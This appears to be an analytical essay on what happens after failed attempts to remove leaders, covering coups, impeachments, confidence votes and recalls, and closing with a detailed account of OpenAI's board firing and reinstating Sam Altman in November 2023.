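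The third kind of information goes to insiders who took no part. They have just seen that a rival faction might have taken over and removed them. They would have less influence under a stronger ruler, but they may prefer that to losing their positions, so they accept measures they would once have resisted. When Stevens built a paramilitary force to balance the army, Momoh, who now commanded that army, did not object. He was personally loyal, and he had learned from the coup that the other senior officers supported Stevens too. This mechanism needs no violence and could well operate in a company, where managers who owe their jobs to the incumbent would have reason to unite behind their leader after a failed dismissal.

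A failed coup can show that the ruler is strong if loyal forces clearly defeat the plotters, as in Algeria in 1967, when loyal police and air force units drove back the tanks advancing on the capital. But many coups fail for reasons that have little to do with the ruler's strength. *The Morning After*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, mentions bad weather and poor network connections. This is a reason for caution about Little's model, in which surviving an attempt is enough to show everybody that a regime is relatively strong. If an overseer's attempt fails because of an obvious blunder, onlookers may conclude that a more competent one would have worked.

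### Purges, repression and survival

Removing rivals is the most visible thing rulers do after surviving a coup. In *The Morning After*, Nyrup, Bokobza and colleagues (2021) tracked more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016. They compared each country's cabinet turnover in the year after a failed coup with its turnover in years without a coup attempt, adjusting for worldwide changes in each year. According to their summary for the journal's blog, an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet leaves in the year after a failed coup, which is two or three more ministers in a cabinet of 25.

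Dictators choose which ministers to remove with some care. Defence and foreign ministers, vice presidents and deputy prime ministers are at greater risk, especially if they are newcomers or come from outside the ruling party. A loyal veteran with a minor portfolio is no more likely to be removed than in any other year. This suggests that dictators consider what ministers could do to them as well as what those ministers did during the coup.

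This is one of the better-tested findings about failed coups. In *Replication of The Morning After*, Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023) reproduced it exactly from the original data and got mostly the same result with other statistical models. The finding lost statistical significance when they added measures of the regime's protections against coups to the model that already had the most controls.

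They also replaced actual failed coups with the estimated risk of a coup in each year. Countries at higher risk had more cabinet turnover, but this link was no longer significant in comparisons of years under the same ruler. The link between failed coups and turnover holds in those comparisons, so the attempt itself does seem to affect turnover, beyond any effect of the tension that led to it.

Repression spreads beyond the cabinet. Curtice and Arnon used data from 1980 to 2015 on physical integrity rights, which protect people from abuses such as torture and political killing. They found that governments respected these rights less after both successful and failed coups, and that the effect lasted longer after failed ones. Koga's tests on military purges also supported the expectation that both kinds of coup increase repression. Some of the repression that follows a failed coup would therefore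 probably have happened if the coup had succeeded.

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, built a dataset to compare how severely leaders punished failed coups with how long they then stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who purged more severely stayed longer, while democratic leaders gained no advantage from purging. Changes in military spending made no difference for either group. It is hard to know how much of the longer tenure the purges caused, because only a ruler who is already fairly secure can carry out a severe purge, and a weak ruler who tried might provoke another coup.

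If a failed coup lengthens a leader's tenure, it does so because the leader purges opponents. Leaders who faced legal limits on what they could do to opponents gained nothing from a failed coup. This difference between regimes matters more for overseers of companies, who work under law and in public.

Surviving a coup is also a bad sign for a ruler's future. Dahl and Gleditsch cite research finding that both failed and successful coups are followed by more coup attempts and a shorter expected life for the regime. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi kept facing coup attempts even as his personal power grew. After a failed coup in 1975, he cut his twelve-man governing council to five members, and two years later he abolished it. He faced further coup attempts in 1980 and 1993, and ruled largely unconstrained until 2011. Some of the link between one coup and the next must come from whatever made the country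 coup-prone in the first place. Still, a ruler can gain discretion from a failed coup without becoming any safer, so the rise in personalism does not prove that rulers benefit in every sense.

### Do failed coups ever open a regime up?

Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, argue that a failed coup can push a dictator towards reform. The attempt is credible evidence that people close to him want him gone and may try again, and opening up the political system might remove their reasons for doing so. In their data on authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008, a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance that a country would become a democracy in a given year. They accept that democratisation was still rare and that bad outcomes were far more common.

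Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin doubt that a frightened ruler would choose reform. Sharing power gives rivals offices and a following, which help them organise another coup. The ruler therefore sees it as safer to remove rivals from their positions.

Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, revisited Jonathan Powell's earlier finding by examining the 13 transitions to democracy that had followed failed coups in the original data. In six of them, a successful coup had also taken place recently. In another five, the leader had fallen in some other way, as in Venezuela, where mass protests drove out Marcos Pérez Jiménez in 1958. The remaining two were Madagascar and Zambia. In Madagascar, the government had already scheduled elections when a small group seized a radio station in 1992, and its members were followers of a radical preacher,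 not soldiers.

Only Zambia fits the theory reasonably well. President Kenneth Kaunda, facing riots over food prices, promised a referendum on one-party rule shortly before soldiers tried to overthrow him in June 1990. After the attempt he went further and allowed a multiparty election, which he lost. Powell and colleagues think the coup attempt may have helped change his policy, but note that the protests had already won concessions.

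One case out of 13 is poor support for a general effect. The recheck is not conclusive, because a different measure of democracy yields 23 such transitions, and Powell and colleagues did not examine all of the additional ones in the same detail. But it explains how a statistical analysis could find a link that was mostly not there. The data record the year a country becomes a democracy, while a failed coup often happens after the transition has begun and is sometimes an attempt to stop it.

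Powell and colleagues conclude that failed coups tend to push a country further in the direction it was already heading. Plotters often try to stop something the government has begun. When they fail, the government knows who they are and has a pretext to remove them, along with people who had no part in the plot. In Burkina Faso in 2015, the presidential guard tried to overthrow a transitional government that was preparing to hand over power through elections. The attempt collapsed within a week and left the government stronger. Parliament dissolved the guard, and the elections took place in November.

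A failed coup often strengthens a ruler who is already accumulating power. Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, had the country declared a one-party state in June 1982. In August, junior members of the air force tried to overthrow him, but the attempt was over within a day. Moi replaced the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police, and detained opposition leaders. He also revoked the privilege that let members of parliament obtain information from the president's office, so parliament lost a means of overseeing him because of a coup it had not launched. Over the following year, Moi's allies hinted that Charles Njonjo, a powerful minister, was a traitor, and the party expelled him. An early election in 1983 then removed many of Njonjo's supporters from parliament.

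Turkey followed the same course on a larger scale after July 2016. President Erdoğan called the failed coup "a gift from God" because it gave him a reason to cleanse the army, and within days the government also began dismissing university staff and rounding up judges. Habtom puts the eventual totals at 160,000 people detained and 77,000 arrested, and notes that the authorities also closed or seized publishing houses and confiscated journalists' passports. In Russia, the defence ministry had ordered members of private military companies to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023. The Wagner mercenary company mutinied on 23 June, and after the mutiny collapsed, the state began taking over Wagner's heavy weapons.

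On average, personalism was not rising before failed coups, which is evidence against the idea that these coups mainly speed up what rulers were already doing. But the scores may be too coarse to show a rise shortly before a coup, because each one describes the situation on 1 January and stands for the whole year. In Algeria, President Houari Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council on 10 December 1967, and the army commander he was trying to sideline launched a coup on 14 December. The same yearly increase includes both the power grab and anything Boumédiène gained from surviving the coup. It is unclear how often this happens in the data, but it is probably common because power grabs are one of the main reasons for coups.

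If Powell and colleagues are right, a failed intervention would do the most damage when the incumbent is already gathering power, which is also when an overseer has the best reason to intervene. But that incumbent would probably have gained power anyway, so the overseer should count as damage only how much the intervention sped this up.

Dahl and Gleditsch offer another reason why failed coups turn out so differently. They examined every shift towards or away from democracy, using exact dates to tell which event came first. Where large numbers of people were mobilising against the government, coups were more likely to lead to democratic change, and a coup almost doubled the effect of the mobilisation. A ruler who faces a split elite and a crowd at the same time has more reason to make concessions. Without such mobilisation, successful coups tended to make countries more autocratic, but failed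 ones had no systematic effect in that direction. This is compatible with the rise in personalism, because a dictator can take control of promoting officers and choosing ministers without changing any of the institutions that a measure of democracy records.

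## Impeachments, confidence votes and recalls that fail

A president who survives an impeachment usually has to keep governing alongside the legislators who backed it, because they still hold their seats, whereas a ruler who survives a coup can imprison the plotters. Lawful attempts also fail far more often than coups do, so there are many surviving leaders to study.

*Post-Impeachment* (Huq, 2020) mentions a project in which Huq and two other law professors, Tom Ginsburg and David Landau, compare how countries remove presidents. They counted at least 210 proposals to impeach a head of state in 61 countries between 1990 and 2018. Only 42 attempts reached a vote on impeachment, and 22 of those votes passed. Ten presidents lost office through impeachment, and nine more left before the process ended.

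Fewer than 5 per cent of proposals ended in removal, but about half of the motions that came to a vote passed. Legislators seldom force a vote without first estimating their support, and many who propose impeachment don't expect a vote. A member of the US House of Representatives can introduce a resolution and get credit from supporters, knowing that it will probably go no further.

The three law professors also looked for damage to democracy, using Polity, an index that runs from −10 for total autocracy to +10 for total democracy. Only one of about twenty failed votes preceded a marked decline. A motion against President Ange-Félix Patassé of the Central African Republic failed in 2002, and the country's score dropped from 5 to −1. But a rebel general, François Bozizé, overthrew Patassé in March 2003, and the coup is a more likely cause of the drop than the failed motion.

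This is good evidence that failed impeachments rarely wreck a democracy, but it doesn't settle whether they strengthen incumbents. Polity rates a country's institutions, including formal limits on the executive, so its score would reflect a drastic seizure of power. But a president could come out of a trial with a more obedient party and a more timid opposition without the score changing.

### Which presidents face attempts

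The political scientist Young Hun Kim studied directly elected presidents, up to 2003, in countries that had become democracies since 1974. About 45 per cent of these countries had an impeachment attempt, and nearly a quarter of the presidents faced one. Kim graded the attempts on four levels: a public call by a group of legislators, a formal effort to put impeachment on the agenda, a failed vote and a successful one.

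Presidents were more likely to face an attempt to remove them if they were involved in a scandal, held strong powers or faced a hostile civil society. Protests helped to set off attempts only when they were aimed at the president personally. General strikes and demonstrations against the government had no such effect.

Presidents were best protected from removal when their own party held a large share of seats. Seats held by coalition partners made no significant difference, probably because partners leave when things go badly. Removing a president usually requires both an opposition that controls the legislature and some defectors from the president's side. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau found only one purely presidential system in which a majority party voted to remove its own president. This happened in Paraguay in 1999, and Raúl Cubas Grau resigned shortly before the Senate could complete his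 removal.

Since powerful presidents attract more attempts, a comparison of survivors with other presidents would make survival look more profitable than it is.

Failed attempts don't seem to discourage new ones. Preliminary evidence from the count of 210 proposals suggests that impeachment motions become more likely in a country after the first one, though this may be partly because some countries are more quarrelsome than others. Ukraine alone had 25 proposals in the period. A lack of attempts doesn't prove that a political system is healthy. Russia had 13 proposals in the 1990s and none after Vladimir Putin came to power.

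### Three South Korean presidents

South Korea has impeached three elected presidents under the same rules, with different results. Two-thirds of the National Assembly must vote for impeachment. The president is then suspended immediately, and the prime minister takes over the president's duties. The Constitutional Court then decides whether to remove the president.

The assembly impeached Roh Moo-hyun in March 2004, after his party had split. His party won a slim majority in the April parliamentary election, while he was suspended. In May the court ruled that his offences were too minor to justify removal, and he resumed his duties with far more support in the assembly than before. Few lawful attempts to remove a leader have strengthened the incumbent so clearly, though the majority lasted only about a year.

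In December 2016, after huge protests over the influence of President Park Geun-hye's confidante Choi Soon-sil, 234 of the National Assembly's 300 members voted to impeach Park, including some from her own party. The Constitutional Court, which had reinstated Roh, unanimously removed her three months later. *How Citizens Reshaped the Path of Presidential Impeachment in Korea* compares the two cases and concludes that public support or resistance matters most to the outcome. That is plausible, but Park's offences were also much graver than Roh's, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of public anger from that of the offences that caused it.

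South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol survived a first impeachment vote but was impeached a week later. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). The assembly demanded an end to martial law, and Yoon lifted it six hours after declaring it. The opposition tried to impeach him on 7 December, but his party boycotted the vote. Only 195 members took part, so the motion could not get the 200 votes it needed.

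Parliamentary rules did not allow the same motion twice in one session, so the opposition opened a new session and promised to hold a vote every week. Yoon's party had said it would arrange an orderly early exit for him, but on 12 December he went on television, defended martial law and vowed to fight. Two days later the second motion passed with 204 votes, at least twelve of them from his own party. The court removed him in April 2025. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that he received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026, in addition to the 23-year sentence in a separate case.

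The failed vote did the opposition very little harm because it could try again so soon. The failure also left Yoon's party responsible for a president who would not go along with its plan. If the rules had made the opposition wait a year, the boycott might well have kept him in office.

All of these impeachments took place while the opposition controlled the assembly, as European Democracy Hub's *South Korea's democracy both resilient and fragile* points out. But Roh Tae-woo and Kim Dae-jung also faced opposition majorities, and neither was impeached.

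### Acquittal in the United States

In the United States the House can impeach a president by a simple majority, but the Senate needs two-thirds to convict, and it has never convicted a president. House Republicans impeached Bill Clinton in December 1998 for perjury and obstruction of justice, over his false statements about a sexual relationship. They had far too few votes in the Senate to convict him. Clinton's Gallup approval rating reached 73 per cent just after the House vote, and all 45 Democratic senators voted to acquit. Republicans fared worse than Clinton, as they had lost five House seats in the November election, during the inquiry, and Newt Gingrich stepped down as Speaker.

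Clinton's popularity had been high throughout, so the impeachment can't account for most of it. He was also serving his second and last term, so acquittal could not keep him in office beyond it.

The Senate acquitted Donald Trump in his first impeachment trial in February 2020, and he lost the election that November. On the closer charge, 48 senators voted to convict, including only one Republican, Mitt Romney. Huq wrote that the acquittal would "merely ratify an absence of legal constraints on presidential action" that had long existed. If he is right, the failed attempt showed how little effective power Congress already had against a president whose party stood by him, and did not reduce that power further.

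The House impeached Trump again in January 2021, after his supporters stormed the Capitol. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach and seven Republican senators voted to convict, but the Senate fell ten votes short of conviction. Trump had left office before the trial, but a conviction would have let the Senate bar him from returning. Of the ten House Republicans, four retired and four lost primary elections in 2022, so only two kept their seats. Trump won the presidency again in 2024.

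The aftermath of Trump's second acquittal comes closest to that of a failed coup. The votes were public, so Trump and his supporters knew exactly which Republicans had turned against him. He had no power to arrest them, but Republican primary voters could end their careers. By his second term, the party had fewer members who had shown any willingness to restrain him.

Neither Clinton's acquittal nor Trump's first one stopped Congress from impeaching again. The first two presidential impeachments, of Andrew Johnson and Clinton, were 130 years apart, while Trump's two were 13 months apart. But impeachment could lose its force even if Congress uses it often. Whittington (2021), in *Is Presidential Impeachment Like a Coup?*, considers the claim that impeaching an elected president has become obsolete. He compares it with the right of presidential electors to choose whomever they like, which still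 formally exists but hardly anyone would now accept as legitimate. Repeated party-line acquittals could make impeachment obsolete in the same way, because each one gives the president's supporters another reason to see the next attempt as a partisan trick.

### Presidents who struck back

In 1991 members of Sri Lanka's parliament moved to impeach President Ranasinghe Premadasa, with support from some of his own party. Premadasa expelled the dissidents from the party, and under the constitution they therefore lost their seats. An overseer is in a weak position if the incumbent can choose its members.

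In March 1993 a motion to remove Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, narrowly failed in the congress, and most voters expressed confidence in him in a referendum the following month. In September he dissolved parliament by decree, although the constitution gave him no right to. Parliament voted to remove him, and in October the army shelled its building on his orders. A new constitution that December made the presidency much stronger. Legislators tried to impeach him again in 1999, partly over the attack on parliament, but failed.

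Peru's president Alberto Fujimori had done much the same in 1992. He dissolved Congress, and it voted to remove him afterwards, but by then the vote had no effect. He stayed in power until 2000.

Both men won because the army obeyed them rather than the legislature. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau treat Russia as an exception because it was hardly a democracy in 1993. That is reasonable when asking whether impeachment harms established democracies, but Russia is one of the more relevant cases for an overseer who cannot be sure the implementers will obey. Yeltsin survived the first attempt lawfully and had six months to prepare for the second.

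### Motions that nobody expects to pass

Only about 5 per cent of no-confidence motions in advanced parliamentary democracies since 1960 have ended a government. In the model Laron Williams presents in *Unsuccessful Success?* (2011), opposition parties propose them anyway to send a signal to voters, because the debate lets them attack the government's competence and display their own. He tested this on 20 democracies between 1960 and 2008 and found that governing parties lost votes after no-confidence motions, while the parties that had proposed them gained votes. The gain was larger for parties that looked capable of governing.

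Alexis Tsipras, the leader of the Greek party Syriza, brought one such motion in November 2013. Williams and Somer-Topcu (2014), in *Motions of no confidence can negatively impact upon the public's view*, write that even Syriza did not quite expect to win the 151 votes it needed. The debate let Tsipras blame the government for the effects of austerity before a national audience, and Syriza won the next election.

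In Denmark in 1974, a motion against Poul Hartling's minority government narrowly failed, but the debate made it clear that he could not get his economic programme through parliament. Hartling called an election in which his party nearly doubled its seats, but he still lost office because the other parties would not keep him in power.

How much of the lost support the motions cause is less clear. *Cabinet Reshuffles and Parliamentary No-Confidence Motions*, which covers 316 governments in 16 democracies, finds that a reshuffle makes a motion more likely. Prime ministers often reshuffle their cabinets after a scandal or a policy failure, so the opposition tends to propose motions when a government is already in trouble and might have lost votes anyway. Williams and Somer-Topcu found that opposition parties in 19 democracies moved their policies away from the government's after a motion if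 the economy was shrinking. A failed motion seems to hurt a government most when voters have other reasons to believe the accusation.

### Votes inside the leader's own party

A vote among a leader's own colleagues can be much more damaging than an opposition motion, which shows only that the opposition opposes the government. In December 2018 Conservative members of the British parliament held a secret ballot on Theresa May's leadership. She won by 200 votes to 117, after promising not to lead the party into the next scheduled general election. Five months later, with her Brexit agreement still blocked in parliament, she announced her resignation. Boris Johnson won a similar ballot by 211 to 148 in June 2022. Within about a month, more than 50 ministers and aides had resigned and Johnson had announced his own resignation.

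South Africa's parliament elects the president and can remove him through a vote of no confidence, as it could a prime minister. In August 2017 Jacob Zuma survived such a vote, held by secret ballot, by 198 to 177. The opposition parties had only 151 seats, so at least 26 members of his African National Congress must have voted against him. The party forced him out six months later.

These leaders survived the vote, but every colleague learned from the count how many others wanted them gone. A minister thinking of resigning after Johnson's confidence vote knew that 148 colleagues also wanted him out. This common knowledge made the next challenge easier.

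The ballots did not create the discontent, and leaders sometimes recover from a poor result. In 1995 the British prime minister John Major resigned as party leader to force a contest, won it by 218 votes to 89, and stayed in office until he lost the general election two years later.

### Recalls

Only four recalls of American state governors have reached the ballot, and two of the governors survived. Scott Walker of Wisconsin, who had restricted the bargaining rights of public employees, won his recall election in 2012 by a slightly larger margin than in his first election. Gavin Newsom of California defeated a recall in 2021 with about 62 per cent of the vote, almost exactly the share that had elected him in 2018. Both later won another term. Walker gained a national reputation from the fight, but his presidential campaign failed in 2015 and he lost re-election in 2018.

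A recall can do more for an incumbent who is willing to retaliate, because it can identify opponents much as a failed coup does. Venezuelans who wanted to vote on removing Hugo Chávez in 2004 had to sign a petition, and a legislator on his side published their names. Chávez won the vote. People on the list reported losing public jobs and being refused government services.

### What the rules charge for failure

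Without some limit, opponents could try to remove a leader every month. Many constitutions and party rulebooks therefore restrict further attempts after one fails, and a few attach a penalty.

| Overseer | What follows a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| South Korea's National Assembly | No second vote on the same motion in the same session |
| California's voters | No new recall for six months; the state repays the incumbent's costs |
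| British Conservative MPs | No new confidence vote for twelve months |
| Tanzania's parliament | No new motion for twenty months |
| Venezuela's voters | No second petition in the same term |
| Austria's National Council | Dissolution, and a new term for the president |

A long bar on new attempts after one fails gives the incumbent time to govern and gives challengers a reason to wait until they are sure of winning. But it can also protect the leader from another challenge until it expires, so a threatened leader may want an early vote, before the opposition is ready.

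The rules gave May and Johnson each twelve months of protection, but this didn't save either of them. The committee of backbench MPs that ran the ballots could also change the rules, and in 2019 its leaders used the possibility of a rule change to press May for a departure date. A bar that the overseer can change lasts only as long as the overseer wants it to. Tanzania's bar is in the constitution, so a frustrated parliament can't drop it so easily.

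Austria has the harshest rule for failed removals. Under Article 60 of its constitution, the National Council, the lower house, can start removing the president by a two-thirds vote. The president must stop exercising the office at once, and both houses, meeting together, then call a referendum. If voters keep the president, the result counts as a re-election and the National Council is dissolved. The president's total time in office still cannot exceed twelve years.

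Members of the National Council therefore risk their own seats whenever they start the procedure, which should deter frivolous attempts. It should also deter some justified ones, because even members who are certain of the president's misconduct may be unsure how the country will vote. No National Council has ever used the procedure. If one did and lost, the president would have a new mandate and the members who had accused him would have to campaign for re-election.

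### Suspension and the courts

Premadasa and Yeltsin could retaliate because they kept their powers while the legislature was trying to remove them. Suspending a leader during the proceedings prevents this. Roh, Park and Yoon lost control of the government on the day the assembly impeached them. In Brazil, the president is suspended for up to 180 days once the Senate opens a trial. Clinton and Trump kept running the executive branch throughout the trials they faced in office.

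The drawback is that suspension gives accusers part of what they want before anyone has judged the case. After Yoon's suspension, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president and refused to appoint three judges the assembly had chosen for the Constitutional Court. On 27 December 2024 the assembly impeached him as well, which suspended him too. The court rejected the case in March by seven votes to one, and Han returned to office.

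By the definition used here, that was a failed intervention. But Han's stand-in, Choi Sang-mok, had appointed two of the three judges on 31 December, raising the number of judges from six to eight. Removing a president takes six votes. The assembly lost its case against Han but got most of what it had impeached him for. An overseer with the power to suspend can achieve a lot with a weak case, which is a reason to keep suspensions short and have someone else review them.

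Requiring a court to confirm an impeachment slows removal. In 2004 the delay gave South Korean voters time to side with Roh. The court also used his case to explain that removal required a violation of the law grave enough to justify dismissing an elected president. The failed attempt therefore gave the assembly a clearer idea of what it would need to prove, and the court later applied the same test to Park and Yoon.

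A ruling can also settle whom to obey. While Yoon was suspended but still president, his security service blocked investigators who came to arrest him, and later that month his supporters stormed a courthouse. Won feared more violence whichever way the court ruled. The court upheld the impeachment unanimously, and the presidential office lowered its flag twenty minutes later. International IDEA's *Constitutional Court upholds President Yoon's impeachment* (2025) mentions that conservative judges joined the decision. That must have made it harder for officials who had served a conservative president to treat the ruling as an attack by the other side.

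### Going around the procedure

If the lawful route is too difficult, opponents may look for another one. Ecuador's Congress wanted to remove President Abdalá Bucaram in February 1997, six months into his term, but lacked the two-thirds majority that impeachment required. The constitution also let Congress remove a president for mental incapacity by a simple majority, and members declared him incapacitated by 44 votes to 34. Bucaram was erratic and called himself "the crazy one", but he was not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. Congress then tried to install its own leader in place of the vice president. Ecuador had seven presidents in the next ten years, none of whom served a full term.

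In Honduras the legislature had no power to impeach. Only the Supreme Court could remove a president, and only after a criminal conviction. By 2009 President Manuel Zelaya had lost the support of most of Congress, including much of his own party, over his plans for a vote on rewriting the constitution. Soldiers took him from his home and flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress declared the presidency vacant the same day. Most other governments called his removal a coup, and the Organization of American States suspended Honduras. In 2013 the country gave its legislature the power to impeach.

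Both attempts succeeded in that the incumbent left office and did not return, but they damaged the institutions that carried out the removal. Kim suggests that frequent use of impeachment may be one reason unconstitutional methods have become less attractive in new democracies. If so, some failed impeachments are worth accepting, because the people behind them might otherwise have turned to the army for help.

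### When survival helps the incumbent

The votes themselves contain a useful clue to what happens next, which is how many people on the incumbent's own side wanted removal.

| Incumbent | Ballot | Own side voting against | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1999 | Open | 0 of 45 senators | Finished his last term |
| Trump, 2020 | Open | 1 of 53 senators | Lost the next election, kept his party |
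| Trump, 2021 | Open | 7 of 50 senators | Won the presidency in 2024 |
| Zuma, 2017 | Secret | At least 26 of 249 members | Forced out after six months |
| May, 2018 | Secret | 117 of 317 members | Announced resignation after five months |
| Johnson, 2022 | Secret | 148 of 359 members | Announced resignation after one month |

Six well-known cases are weak evidence, and Clinton and Trump also had fixed terms, which made them harder to remove than the other three leaders. But secrecy probably matters by itself. In an open vote, members who are afraid of the leader's supporters will hide their doubts, so the leader looks more secure than he is. A secret ballot lets them express those doubts without being identified. South Korea votes on impeachment by secret ballot, which helps explain why Yoon's party told its members to stay away from the first vote. The boycott kept anyone from learning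 how many of them wanted him removed.

The incumbents who came out stronger had support that their overseers could not control. Roh had the voters, Yeltsin had the army, and Trump had Republican primary voters. The attempts to remove them gave them an occasion to use that support against their overseers. May, Johnson and Zuma depended on the same colleagues who had just voted on them, so they had nobody else to appeal to when more of those colleagues withdrew their support.

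The survivors who came out stronger mostly gained freedom of action, not extra time in office. Roh and Clinton left when their terms ended, as they would have without an impeachment. The data on impeachments include no measure like the personalism score for dictators, so they can't show whether the average gain is larger or smaller than after a failed coup. The gain is probably smaller where legislators keep their seats and can try again, and where the incumbent cannot find out who voted against him.

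## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff and the company's largest investor took his side. He had no voters or soldiers to call on, but the board could not easily replace the staff or the investor.

### The board's legal position

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit, because large AI systems cost more than a charity could raise. According to Lawfare, the company was legally required to uphold the nonprofit's mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity, and its investors could earn only limited returns.

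The nonprofit's board, which also governed the company, had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who held no shares in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

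Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for Altman's removal, so his critics needed the votes of all four other directors. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but that it had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

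Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the board. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft had a right to approve "major decisions", such as mergers, payouts to investors and changes to the company's structure. The directors did not need Microsoft's approval to dismiss the chief executive and did not consult it.

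### The case against Altman

Most of the evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. He claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, and he wanted Altman removed. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after two hours, without ruling on their merits, because he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*. Musk said he would appeal, UNB reported.

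The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case, but they include messages people sent during the crisis, which are better evidence of what those people were doing than their later explanations.

The main document in the case against Altman was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors at their request. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he spent about a year collecting evidence. In his deposition, he said that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not checked her accounts with several of the people named in the memo because, he said, "it didn't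 occur to me". He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

Toner told the jury there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal but a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She learned of ChatGPT's release only after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

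Altman rejected this description and testified that he was honest and trustworthy. He described ChatGPT's release as a "research preview" of existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release.

Executives at Microsoft suspected a personal conflict. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote in an email during the crisis that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that there may have been some "jealousies" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Rivalry could explain why Sutskever gathered the evidence, but it would not make the evidence false. Scott and Nadella also had little information, since the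 directors had not told Microsoft what Altman was alleged to have done.

Altman's critics on the board had a reason to hurry, because they would lose their majority if an ally of his replaced Toner. In October 2023 she had published an article that praised Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

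### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November 2023 the four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman. They told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

The directors told Altman he was fired at noon on Friday, California time. He later called it an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026). Lopatto, who reported on his testimony for The Verge, wrote that the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. When he warned that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, they said it was too late to stop it. The post appeared at once. In it, the directors gave their reason in one sentence, writing that Altman had not been consistently candid and that this had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". They also wrote that they expected a "seamless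 transition".

Murati had phoned Nadella and Scott ten to fifteen minutes before Altman heard the news. The directors had taken Brockman off the board but expected him to stay as president. He resigned within hours, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had finished the paperwork for a new subsidiary for Altman to run and could file it when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the shares they were due to receive.

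The directors also looked for outside help. Sutskever recalled that over the weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her position made sense for a charity whose purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company, but it can't have reassured employees, and Sutskever disagreed. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner also said one of OpenAI's lawyers had told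 her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign immediately.

On Sunday the board said it "firmly stands by its decision". Murati told Nadella that she would not sign the statement. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. In one, Murati confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

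The texts leave some doubt about how firm the board was. Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and said D'Angelo was trying to get them to agree on a new arrangement. Murati replied that the directors were convinced Altman had to go. They may have disagreed with one another, or Altman may have thought they would give in because they were willing to talk.

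On Monday, employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to quit and join Altman at Microsoft. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed as well. More than 750 employees eventually signed.

The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive but without a board seat. The board would consist of D'Angelo and two newcomers: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever joined the vote to bring Altman back. *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) reported that the change took effect on 29 November, when Murati returned to her old post and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

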